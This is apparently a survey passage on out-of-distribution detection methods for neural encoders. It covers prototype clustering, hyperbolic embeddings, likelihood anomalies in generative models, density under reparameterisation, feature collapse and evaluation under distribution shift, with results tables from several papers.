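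### Several clusters per class

A single tight cluster poorly describes a varied class, such as mugs photographed from the side and from above. PALM, a successor to CIDER, gives every class six prototypes. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that on CIFAR-100, 55 of PALM's 600 prototypes nearly coincided with a prototype of another class, such as leopard with tiger and rose with tulip.

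Their method, APEX, chooses the number of prototypes for each class before training. It embeds the training images with the label-free encoder DINOv2 and fits Gaussian mixtures of various sizes to each class. It then picks the size with the lowest *Bayesian information criterion*, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Training proceeds much as in PALM. The score is a Mahalanobis distance that shrinks for classes whose prototypes are tight and well separated:

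$$S(u)=\min_c\frac{D_c(u)}{1+\alpha\,\mathrm{Conf}(c)},$$

where $\mathrm{Conf}(c)$ summarises the quality of the prototypes of class $c$. The near-OOD columns below use a separate group of test sets.

| Method, trained on CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive, nearest neighbours | 60.2% | 0.861 | 78.3% | 0.790 |
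| CIDER, one prototype | 47.0% | 0.872 | 77.9% | 0.772 |
| PALM, six prototypes | 33.4% | 0.925 | 66.5% | 0.798 |
| Adaptive prototypes, plain score | 30.1% | 0.926 | 63.9% | 0.807 |
| APEX | 29.3% | 0.929 | 63.3% | 0.810 |

Most of the improvement comes from going from one prototype per class to six. Adapting the number to each class removed all the collisions but reduced far-OOD FPR95 by only three points. When Peng and colleagues randomly assigned the chosen numbers to the wrong classes, FPR95 was 30.8%, compared with 30.1% for the right ones. That difference is smaller than the reported variation of 1.3 points, so matching the number to the class may matter little. The methods differed less on ImageNet-100, where FPR95 was 37.5% for CIDER, 33.9% for PALM and 32.4% for APEX.

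### Clusters arranged by a class hierarchy

CIDER pushes all classes apart alike, although a cat is more like a dog than like a truck. Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025), in *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, arrange the classes according to a known hierarchy. They use *hyperbolic space*, in which the room available grows so fast with distance from the centre that a branching tree fits with little distortion. Their version is the inside of a ball of radius 1, with the distance

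$$d(x,y)=\cosh^{-1}\!\left(1+\frac{2\|x-y\|^2}{(1-\|x\|^2)(1-\|y\|^2)}\right).$$

Distances grow rapidly towards the edge. Two points at radius 0.9 in perpendicular directions are 5.2 apart, almost as far as the path between them through the centre, which is 5.9 long. Specific classes therefore sit near the edge and general categories nearer the centre. An unfamiliar input near the centre is about equally far from many classes.

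Kasarla and colleagues first place the prototypes so that distances between them match distances in the hierarchy. They add a penalty that keeps categories at the same level equally far from the centre, so that small branches don't drift inwards. They then fix the prototypes and train the encoder with a classification loss that gives a class a higher probability the closer its prototype is to the input's embedding.

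On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was lower than with an ordinary classifier for all 13 existing scores tested. The gains were less uniform on near-OOD data, where AUROC fell for five of the 13. On ImageNet-100, FPR95 for nearest neighbours rose from 37% to 46%.

Their CIFAR-100 experiments also allow a comparison of several kinds of clusters under the nearest-neighbour score.

| Training | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | Near-OOD AUROC |
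|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 48.0% | 0.833 | 0.785 |
| CIDER | 43.2% | 0.862 | 0.754 |
| PALM | 38.3% | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Hyperbolic, 128 dimensions | 35.8% | 0.895 | 0.785 |

Giving each class its own cluster clearly improved average results. On near-OOD data, however, the ordinary classifier matched the hyperbolic encoder, came within half a percentage point of PALM and beat CIDER. Gaps between clusters help detect inputs that fall into them, but images that closely resemble a known class often land inside that class's cluster.

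## Whether low density marks an unfamiliar input

Most of the detectors described so far flag an input when few training embeddings lie near its own. This works only if unfamiliar inputs have embeddings in low-density regions. Balestriero and colleagues propose using the density an encoder learns to find outliers. Others argue that densities computed from neural networks mostly measure how simple an image is, or that density depends too much on the choice of coordinates to define an outlier. The dispute began with generative models, which estimate the density of raw images.

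### House numbers under a model of photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and computed the density it assigned to images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. They report *bits per dimension*, the negative base-2 log-density divided by the number of pixel values (3,072 for these images), so a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464, and house numbers averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical photograph. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow on this pair of datasets.

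The anomaly also appeared in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones. It persisted throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. But it occurred in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers.

A flow's log-density is the sum of a Gaussian term and a volume term, which corrects for how much the flow stretches space. In Glow, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, which is the correct order, but the volume term reversed it. Flows whose volume term is the same for every image also gave house numbers the higher density, so the volume term can't be the whole cause.

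Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that house numbers get high density because their pixel values vary less. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested this by adding faint noise to the house numbers. The noise raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the 0.06262 of the CIFAR-10 photographs, but their density fell below that of the photographs. Pixel variance therefore doesn't explain the anomaly. (The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but the change in pixel variance fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels.)

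### Typicality, complexity and poor fit

In their 2019 paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that house numbers lie in a region of high density but tiny volume, like the centre of a Gaussian. This would explain why samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers. Their test compares the average log-density of a batch of inputs with the training average and flags the batch if it is too high or too low. The test detected several of the difficult datasets, but its results on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

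Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blame the influence of image complexity on the likelihood. They correct for it with a general-purpose compressor. If the compressor stores image $x$ in $L(x)$ bits, the score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

A compressor implicitly gives $x$ a probability of $2^{-L(x)}$, so the score is a likelihood ratio between the compressor and the trained model. The score flags images to which the model assigns a low likelihood relative to their complexity.

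Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the models are wrong. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples, so house numbers have zero density under the true distribution and a perfect model would separate the two sets completely. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) also blames poor fit, and points out that developers choose models by their likelihood on held-out ordinary data, which doesn't test the density anywhere else. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* reports that such models detect outliers well with a different test, borrowed from time-series statistics, and concludes more cautiously that a failed likelihood test isn't clear proof of a bad model.

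These explanations are more compatible than they look. Let $P$ be the distribution of ordinary images, $Q$ that of the OOD images and $p_\theta$ the model's density. Kim and colleagues use the identity

$$\mathbb E_P[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb E_Q[\log p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|p_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|p_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. Suppose a model fits the photographs almost perfectly but leaks a share of $2^{-100}$ of its probability onto house numbers, spread over them just as real ones are. Then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p_\theta)$ is 100 bits and $\mathrm{KL}(P\|p_\theta)$ is practically zero. If house numbers vary half as widely as photographs along each of the 3,072 dimensions, their entropy is 3,072 bits lower. The right-hand side is then 100 − 3,072 = −2,972 bits, close to the gap that Glow showed.

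Such a model would produce a house number about once in $2^{100}$ samples, and this error would barely increase its training loss. So Zhang and colleagues can be right that the model is wrong, while low complexity explains why such a small error affects density so much. Better likelihoods on ordinary data therefore needn't remove the anomaly.

### Reading density from an encoder

If an encoder is trained to produce Gaussian embeddings, the density of the embeddings is known, but the original images have a different density. Balestriero and colleagues recover the image density from how strongly the encoder stretches the space around each image.

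A one-dimensional example shows why stretching reveals density. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, with a density of 1.5 in the lower half and 0.5 in the upper half. An encoder that keeps their order and spreads them evenly over the same interval must map the lower half, which contains 75% of the data, onto the lower 75% of the interval. Its slope is therefore 1.5 in the lower half and 0.5 in the upper half, the same as the density of the data.

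With more dimensions, the *Jacobian* $J_f(x)$, the matrix of derivatives of the encoder $f$ at $x$, takes the place of the slope. Its singular values $\sigma_k$ are the factors by which the encoder stretches small steps in different directions. The change-of-variables formula becomes

$$p_f(u)=\int_{\{x:\,f(x)=u\}}\frac{p(x)}{\prod_k\sigma_k(J_f(x))}\,dx ,$$

where the integral covers all inputs with embedding $u$. In many dimensions, a rescaled Gaussian is nearly uniform on a sphere, so the left side is nearly constant. If only one input maps to each embedding, $p(x)$ must then be proportional to the product of the singular values. The logarithm of this product is the score:

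$$\text{JEPA-SCORE}(x)=\sum_k\log\sigma_k(J_f(x)).$$

A low value means low density.

If several inputs share an embedding, the formula fixes only the sum of their ratios of density to stretch. Suppose two inputs with densities 0.9 and 0.1 share an embedding, and their ratios must add up to 2. Stretch factors of 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy this, but so do 0.48 and 0.8, which make the rarer input look denser. Inputs often share an embedding because training pulls all views of an image together. Balestriero and colleagues allow for this by averaging over the views, but averaging doesn't account for unrelated images with the same embedding.

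The argument has a larger gap for images unlike the training data, such as X-rays. Where the training data have zero density, the formula holds for any amount of stretch, so the theory can't be used to predict what score an X-ray will get.

Balestriero and colleagues first tested the score on synthetic Gaussian mixtures, whose true density they knew. Its correlation with the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. The correlation usually rose with more training samples. For 64-dimensional inputs, it rose from 0.64 with 512 samples to 0.90 with 4,096, but for 256-dimensional inputs, it fell from 0.82 to 0.76 over the same range.

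Balestriero and colleagues then used large existing encoders to score 5,000 images each from ImageNet and several other collections, including handwritten digits and galaxies. Galaxies scored much lower than ImageNet photographs. The digits and galaxies also scored lower with encoders trained on larger collections than with a version of I-JEPA trained only on ImageNet-1k. (I-JEPA learns to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of an image.) Their explanation is that such images make up a smaller share of a larger collection. This is a problem for a detector, because digits and galaxies are most clearly unfamiliar to the encoder trained only on ImageNet-1k, yet that encoder gives them higher scores. They show histograms of the scores but report no AUROC.

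### The preference for simple images

Lu and colleagues used Jacobian scores of this kind to rank CIFAR-10 test images by their density under I-JEPA and DINOv2, and compared these rankings with those from generative models. They measured an image's simplicity by how small its file was after JPEG compression. The rank correlation between density and simplicity was 0.58 for I-JEPA, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.90 for PixelCNN++. Smooth images with plain backgrounds received high density estimates, and cluttered images received low ones.

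They also retrained three generative models on only the least dense tenth of the training images, and then on only the single least dense image. The table shows how closely the new rankings of the test images matched those of the original model. Paired figures come from two points in training. iGPT is a transformer that predicts images pixel by pixel.

| Model | Least dense tenth | Single image | No training |
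|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.48 |
| iGPT | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.03 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.02 |

Glow and iGPT assigned higher density to simple images even when trained on a single complicated image. Their density rankings evidently depend very little on which images are common in the training data. PixelCNN++ kept its ranking when trained on a tenth of the data, but when trained on a single image, it assigned higher density to images that resembled that one.

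This is strong evidence against using these generative models' densities for detection, but it applies only partly to encoders. Lu and colleagues didn't retrain I-JEPA or DINOv2, and a rank correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the I-JEPA ranking. DINOv2 was an exception on CIFAR-10, where its ranking had almost no correlation with those of the generative models. Lu and colleagues suspect this happened because the 32 × 32 images were greatly enlarged, while DINOv2 had learned from images that were much larger to begin with. On ImageNet photographs, the rankings from DINOv2, I-JEPA and the diffusion model all correlated with image simplicity, at 0.51 to 0.66.

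Simple images take up little volume, so their true density may well be high, and JEPA-SCORE's tendency to score them higher doesn't by itself show that it gets the density wrong. The derivation and the synthetic tests therefore still hold, but the wider claim that any successfully trained encoder of this family gives probabilities fit for outlier detection fails. A low score can mean that an image is cluttered rather than rare, and a simple image unlike the training data may pass as familiar. Balestriero and colleagues' examples fit this reading. Among ImageNet birds, flying ones scored high and perched ones low, and a flying bird usually has plain sky behind it.

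But simplicity alone can't explain encoders' scores either. Handwritten digits are among the simplest images, yet they scored low with the encoders trained on larger collections. Neither paper reports how well the score separates an encoder's training data from a simpler dataset it wasn't trained on, which would settle much of the disagreement.

The best evidence for JEPA-SCORE comes from *LeCellModel* (2026), in which Karin, Bakulin and Yosef trained a small encoder with SIGReg on the gene activity of single cells. In an atlas of 704,296 heart cells, the rank correlation between a cell type's average score and its frequency was 0.86. They also trained on unlabelled blood cells, 1% to 10% of which had received an immune signal. In the three combinations of signal and cell type with a well-established response, JEPA-SCORE picked out the stimulated cells better than seven other detectors whenever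 those cells made up more than 1% of the data. Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance, computed on the same encoder's embeddings, did worse than chance.

So the stretching can carry information that the positions of the embeddings don't. But the stimulated cells were in the training data, so this tests whether the score detects rare inputs, not unfamiliar ones. Karin and colleagues do not show how the score behaves on cells unlike any in training.

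### Changing the coordinates

In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, Le Lan and Dinh argue that low density does not reliably mark an outlier, even if every density estimate is exact. Re-encoding the data invertibly loses no information, so it shouldn't change which inputs count as outliers, but it can change their densities.

The function $y=\Phi(z)$ maps each value of a standard Gaussian variable $z$, with density $\varphi(z)$, to the share of the distribution that lies below it. The slope of $\Phi$ at $z$ is $\varphi(z)$, so the density of $y$ is $\varphi(z)/\varphi(z)=1$ everywhere.

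| $z$ | Density of $z$ | $y=\Phi(z)$ | Density of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.977 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.999 | 1 |

Re-encoding a standard normal variable with its cumulative distribution function makes it uniform, so the values 0 and 3 become equally dense, although 3 was originally about ninety times less dense. A typicality test also fails because every point has the same density, as on a uniform sphere. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable re-encoding can produce almost any density ranking, including the reverse of the original. Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) give an example with an ordinary formula in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, a review for physicists. If $y=z^2$ has the density $ke^{-ky}$, which peaks at $y=0$, then $z$ has a density proportional to $z\,e^{-kz^2}$, which is zero at $z=0$.

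This matters for JEPA-SCORE, which estimates density in pixel coordinates. Squaring every pixel value, which is roughly what software does when it converts an image file to physical light intensities, divides the density by $2z$ for each value $z$. If one image is half as bright as another at every pixel, its density gains a factor of two per value relative to the brighter one. For a CIFAR-sized image, this adds up to 3,072 bits, nearly as large as the gap between photographs and house numbers.

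A detector that works on embeddings seems safer, since nobody re-encodes them after training. Once the encoder is fixed, so are the distances and densities of its embeddings, and the AUROC of a score is a fact about that encoder. The objection therefore doesn't invalidate the good results of Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours. It does rule out the claim that these scores work simply because outliers have low density, since they work only when the particular encoder puts unfamiliar inputs in sparse regions.

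A Gaussian target does not fix the coordinates, so the ambiguity remains. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

Changing the norms gives a simple example that affects every embedding. Suppose an encoder has exactly Gaussian embeddings with *d* = 256, and we keep each embedding's direction but swap short norms for long ones by rank. The 5th percentile, about 14.8, becomes the 95th, about 17.2, and vice versa. The norms still follow the chi distribution and remain independent of direction, so the embeddings are still exactly Gaussian. The swap is reversible except at the origin, so it loses no information elsewhere. But a test that flags low density and had an AUROC of 0.2 before the swap has an AUROC of 0.8 after it.

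Both encoders match the target equally well, so where unfamiliar images go must depend on other parts of training.

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because re-encoding multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. Serrà and colleagues' correction is such a ratio, and the relative Mahalanobis distance approximates one. But the ratio requires a second distribution to represent the unfamiliar inputs, and if that distribution is wrong, the detector misses them. Zhang and colleagues prove that every score, even one based on the true density, does no better than chance against some OOD distributions, so no choice of second distribution works against all of them.

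### Tabular data and the number of dimensions

Low density can be a good sign of unfamiliarity in ordinary tables of measurements. Kim and colleagues tested a simple normalizing flow on 47 such datasets. Flagging low-density inputs gave an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods they compared. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, measurements of yeast proteins, where eight of the other 13 methods also scored below 0.5.

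One of their explanations is that tables have fewer columns than images have pixel values. If the columns are independent, the log-density is a sum over them, and so is the gap in log-density between ordinary and OOD inputs. Suppose each column contributes −0.1 to the gap on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The average gap grows in proportion to the number of columns, *d*, but its standard deviation grows only as $\sqrt d$. The AUROC is therefore about 0.38 with ten columns and 0.0008 with a thousand.

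They checked this on images by converting each image to roughly independent components, keeping only some of them, and training a flow on those. The table gives AUROC by number of components kept.

| Training data → OOD data | 1,024 | 512 | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.231 | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 → house numbers | 0.084 | 0.116 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| Faces → house numbers | 0.121 | 0.178 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
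| House numbers → CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.914 | 0.862 |

Adding dimensions made the wrong rankings worse and the right one better. The extra dimensions amplify the anomaly but don't create it, since all three wrong rankings were still below chance with 30 components.

The other explanation is that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Kim and colleagues report that CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, therefore vary in only about 11 to 26 effective dimensions. In many tables, the effective dimension is close to or above half the number of columns. The evidence that this affects detection is thin. Of the 28 datasets on which the flow did not rank first or second, 82% had an effective dimension below half the number of columns, but Kim and colleagues don't give the share for the 19 on which it did.

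Low density seems to mark unfamiliar inputs more reliably for embeddings than for pixels. The flow beat the six other deep-learning methods on nine of ten sets of image and text embeddings. Its AUROC was 0.953 for CIFAR-10 and 0.584 for house numbers, and never fell below 0.5. But the anomalies in these sets are mostly other classes from the same collection, so the results don't repeat the 2018 test that exposed the problem by using a simpler dataset from a different source.

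High dimension also causes trouble when unfamiliar inputs differ in only a few directions. Kim and colleagues had flows separate two Gaussians with the same spread but different means, and with some activation functions the AUROC approached 0.5 as the dimension grew. They don't blame dimension alone, but a norm test has the same weakness as the plain Mahalanobis score, in which ordinary variation along the other directions can hide a shift along one. For a standard Gaussian and a shift of 4, which adds 16 to the average squared norm, treating the squared norms as roughly normal gives

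$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{16}{\sqrt{4d+64}}\right),$$

which is 0.92 for *d* = 16, 0.69 for *d* = 256 and 0.56 for *d* = 3,072. A score that measured only the shifted direction would reach 0.998 whatever the dimension, but its designer would have to know that direction in advance.

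## What the encoder discards, and detection under distribution shift

Two inputs that share an embedding get the same value from any score computed only from embeddings. A similar limit applies to whole datasets. Let $P_u$ and $Q_u$ be the distributions of in-distribution and OOD embeddings, and let $A$ be the set of embeddings that a detector flags. Then

$$Q_u(A)-P_u(A)\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P_u,Q_u).$$

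The left side is the share of OOD inputs caught minus the false-alarm rate. The right side, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference any set could give. If the two distributions are identical, this distance is zero and every score has an AUROC of 0.5.

Prior matching doesn't remove this limit. Suppose each input has three entries. In the training data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal draws, and $x_3$ always lies within 0.1 of zero. The linear encoder $f(x)=(x_1,x_2)$ ignores $x_3$, and its embeddings follow an isotropic Gaussian exactly. The input (0.8, −1.1, 50) is unlike anything in training, but its embedding is (0.8, −1.1), whose norm of 1.36 is close to the typical radius of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Both the density score and the norm test therefore accept the input. JEPA-SCORE, which measures stretching, also fails because a linear encoder stretches space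 the same way at every input.

Another encoder, $g(x)=(x_1+x_3,\;x_2)$, matches the target almost as well, because $x_3$ hardly varies in training. It maps the same input to (50.8, −1.1), which any of the usual scores would flag. The target distribution doesn't favour $g$ over $f$ in any way that matters for detection.

Real encoders ignore far more than one direction. *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) points out that a ResNet-18 reduces an image of 150,528 values to an embedding of 512. There are $2^{1{,}204{,}224}$ possible images with 8-bit values but at most $2^{16{,}384}$ embeddings with 32-bit entries, so huge numbers of images must share an embedding. Nearly all of those images are noise, so we can infer little from the count about the images a detector will receive.

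But Liang and colleagues also slightly altered chest X-rays and lung scans so that their embeddings almost matched those of ImageNet photographs. The average difference per entry was mostly below 0.1% of the largest entry. This doesn't show that unaltered X-rays share embeddings with photographs. A detector that also uses the input can avoid the problem, for example by decoding the embedding and comparing the result with the input. The decoder would turn the altered X-ray's embedding into the photograph, which looks nothing like the X-ray.

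### Three ways to lose information

Training on altered views can teach the encoder to ignore the alteration. Suppose each view adds a random amount $t$ of a fixed pattern $b$ to the image, such as a change in brightness. With a linear encoder $W$, the embeddings of two views with amounts $t$ and $t'$ differ by $(t-t')\,Wb$, so the agreement loss is lowest when $Wb=0$. The encoder then ignores the pattern at any strength. A nonlinear encoder can ignore an alteration at some strengths but not others. For example, the one trained with PolarReg missed mild blur but detected strong blur.

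There is little direct evidence for this cause. The best comes from the CSI experiments, where AUROC dropped when training treated rotated copies as views of the same image. The OOD images were new classes, not rotated pictures, so by learning to ignore rotation, the encoder also lost information about content.

Training on class labels causes a different loss of information, because it doesn't require the encoder to keep features that don't help predict the labels. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 to classify the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy. This task doesn't require the features that distinguish cats from dogs. When they tested the network on dogs, the embeddings overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

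*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) extends the argument to training data from a single domain, such as one kind of medical image. It proves that an ideal classifier, which keeps only the information needed to predict its labels, discards everything specific to the domain. In practice, the loss seems less complete. The paper's example of catastrophic failure is an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits, but a detector with no information would accept about 95% of them.

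*Beyond the Class Subspace* trains the classifier with guidance from a second network, the teacher, to try to restore the lost information. On eight single-domain datasets, this lowered a ResNet-50's average FPR95 on images from other domains from 26% to 14% with Mahalanobis distance, and from 35% to 20% with nearest neighbours. A detector using the teacher's own embeddings reached 1%, but it accepted 81% of unfamiliar images from within the domain. An encoder can thus keep plenty of information about an image's domain and still lack the information that separates a new class from the known ones.

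Feature collapse can occur even if the encoder preserves every difference among its training inputs. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the encoder is $f(x)=x$ up to 1 and $f(x)=2-x$ beyond it. No two training inputs share an embedding, but 1.5, which is outside the training range, has the same embedding as 0.5. The training loss doesn't depend on the encoder's output at 1.5, so it can't prevent this.

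*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives a simple check for collapse. An OOD embedding that lies on top of an in-distribution one must have the same density, so if the two groups' densities don't overlap at all, there is no collapse. In the paper's experiment, the densities overlapped for an ordinary encoder and separated for one trained to preserve distances. Overlap doesn't prove collapse, however, since two embeddings can have equal density and still lie far apart. The choice of loss also affects collapse. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two types of feature collapse under LogitNorm, a loss meant to improve detection by rescaling the classifier's raw outputs to a fixed length.

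### Telling a lost signal from a missed one

A detector that performs at chance may have a bad encoder or a bad score. To find out which, researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, on embeddings labelled as in-distribution or OOD. The probe can't serve as a detector, because it needs examples of the OOD data it would have to detect, but it gives an idea of how much information the embeddings hold for separating the two classes.

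*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) did this for networks that predict the properties of crystals. It held out groups of materials, such as oxides or cubic crystals, in 264 combinations of task, network and group. None of the 15 post-hoc scores had an average AUROC above 0.531. The table gives average AUROC by the property the network was trained to predict.

| Predicted property | Linear probe | Best single score | Average of 15 scores |
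|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.569 | 0.522 |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.560 | 0.524 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| Formation energy (perovskites) | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.506 | 0.502 |

For the last three properties, the probe found no difference between the two groups' embeddings, even where their chemical composition differed substantially. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict bulk modulus from coarse quantities such as density and average bond stiffness, whereas refractive index depends on composition in detail. That is plausible, but shear modulus also measures stiffness, and the embeddings for that property retained part of the difference.

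For the first two properties, the scores missed some information that was present. This information was spread unevenly, which the averages don't show. The probe was clearly better than chance in only about 28% of those combinations, though in some it reached nearly 1.

Li and colleagues used linear probes on ImageNet classifiers and called the probe's remaining error irreducible for any score computed from the embeddings. This claim is too strong, because if OOD embeddings have the same mean as the training data but twice the spread, a linear probe performs at chance while a norm test works well. In the crystal study, a nonlinear probe agreed closely with the linear one, so the objection probably matters little there.

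### Encoders that preserve distances

One remedy for feature collapse is to force the encoder to keep different inputs apart. The usual condition is

$$L_1\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|f(x)-f(x')\|\;\le\;L_2\|x-x'\| ,$$

with positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The lower bound rules out the folding encoder above, which sends 0.5 and 1.5 to the same point. The upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from moving the embedding a long way.

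The 2023 tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* describes two ways to encourage this. One, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), from 2020, scores an input by its distance to the nearest class centre. During training, a *gradient penalty* pushes the size of the output's gradient with respect to the input towards a fixed value, so that the output responds to changes in the input without being too sensitive to them.

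The other way is *spectral normalisation*, which limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. It relies on residual layers, which add a correction $h(x)$ to their input. If the correction changes by at most $\alpha<1$ times the change in the input, the triangle inequality gives

$$(1-\alpha)\|x-x'\|\le\|x+h(x)-x'-h(x')\|\le(1+\alpha)\|x-x'\| .$$

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process output layer in a method called SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process). The output layer's uncertainty grows with distance from the training embeddings. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) keeps the ordinary softmax layer and fits one Gaussian per class to the embeddings after training, so its score is the same mixture density that post-hoc methods use.

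The guarantee is loose. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, ten residual layers could shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000 or stretch it by a factor of 58. It also can't cover all images, because any continuous map from 150,528 dimensions to 512 gives some different images the same embedding. SNGP's guarantee therefore refers to a suitable distance on the data manifold, roughly the set of realistic inputs. If the manifold is one of photographs, an X-ray may lie off it, and the guarantee wouldn't apply to that X-ray.

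Pixel distance is also a poor measure of difference in content. Moving a dog a few pixels to the left can change the image more by this measure than replacing its head with a fox's. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) argues that distance-preserving encoders may therefore discard useful information or be oversensitive, depending on the distance used. In its tests, these methods detected OOD data well, but under gradual shifts their uncertainty estimates did not reliably match how often they were wrong. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) notes that gradient penalties are slow to compute and that spectral normalisation restricts the choice of network. An alternative is to make the encoder keep more information regardless of how distance is measured, for example by adding a decoder or a contrastive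 loss.

### Familiar content that looks different

An encoder that keeps everything can instead cause false alarms. If the embedding records blur, lighting and the make of the camera, a detector may flag a familiar dog as out-of-distribution because the photograph is blurred. Standard tests don't expose this problem, since their in-distribution images come from the same source as the training data.

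Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a test that does. It uses four kinds of data: ordinary in-distribution images, covariate-shifted images of known classes, near-OOD and far-OOD. The detector should accept the first two and flag the others. If a share $w$ of the in-distribution test images is covariate-shifted, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}}=(1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{ordinary}}+w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{shifted}} .$$

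For example, a detector might have an AUROC of 0.95 when the familiar images are ordinary photographs and 0.60 when they are all blurred. If half of them are blurred, its AUROC is 0.775.

Yang and colleagues also propose a score for this setting. It combines a probability for high-level features, which reflect both content and style, with one for low-level statistics, which reflect only style, so that the style cancels. The relative Mahalanobis distance similarly cancels shared directions. A single uncorrected score can't distinguish a change in style from a change in content. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared scores for several kinds of OOD data, using CIFAR-10 as training data, and found that each kind's scores differed clearly from those of the training data but overlapped heavily with those of the other kinds.

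Whether a detector should accept a blurred photograph of a dog depends on how the task is defined, and *ImageNet-OOD* contrasts two definitions. New-class detection treats every blurred or otherwise altered photograph of a known class as in-distribution, while failure detection treats only those the classifier still gets right as in-distribution. Failure detection suits a user who wants to avoid wrong answers, but the correct decision then depends on the classifier as well as the image.

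Full-spectrum tests can also mislead if the in-distribution and OOD images differ in style. If all the new classes appear as sketches, a detector that only picks out sketches will score well without detecting new classes. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore matches the styles of its in-distribution and OOD images.

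### Brain recordings and driving videos

Two studies from August 2026 tested detectors outside the usual image collections. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a classifier to tell normal from abnormal EEGs, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. They then altered the test recordings in ways that can happen by accident in a clinic, such as plugging electrodes into the wrong sockets, and counted the altered recordings as OOD.

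They compared scores from the classifier with scores from a generative model trained on the same recordings without labels. One of the generative model's scores is SITN (signal in the noise), which converts a recording into noise and tests whether the noise looks like independent Gaussian draws. The table gives AUROC for one strong version of each alteration.

| Alteration | Mahalanobis (classifier) | Softmax confidence (classifier) | Likelihood (generative) | SITN (generative) |
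|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling rate | 0.654 | 0.383 | 0.143 | 0.989 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.775 | 0.526 | 0.823 | 0.942 |
| Different reference electrodes | 0.786 | 0.752 | 0.940 | 0.996 |
| Slow waves removed (high-pass filter) | 0.285 | 0.446 | 0.367 | 0.872 |
| Fast waves removed (low-pass filter) | 0.541 | 0.511 | 0.016 | 0.990 |

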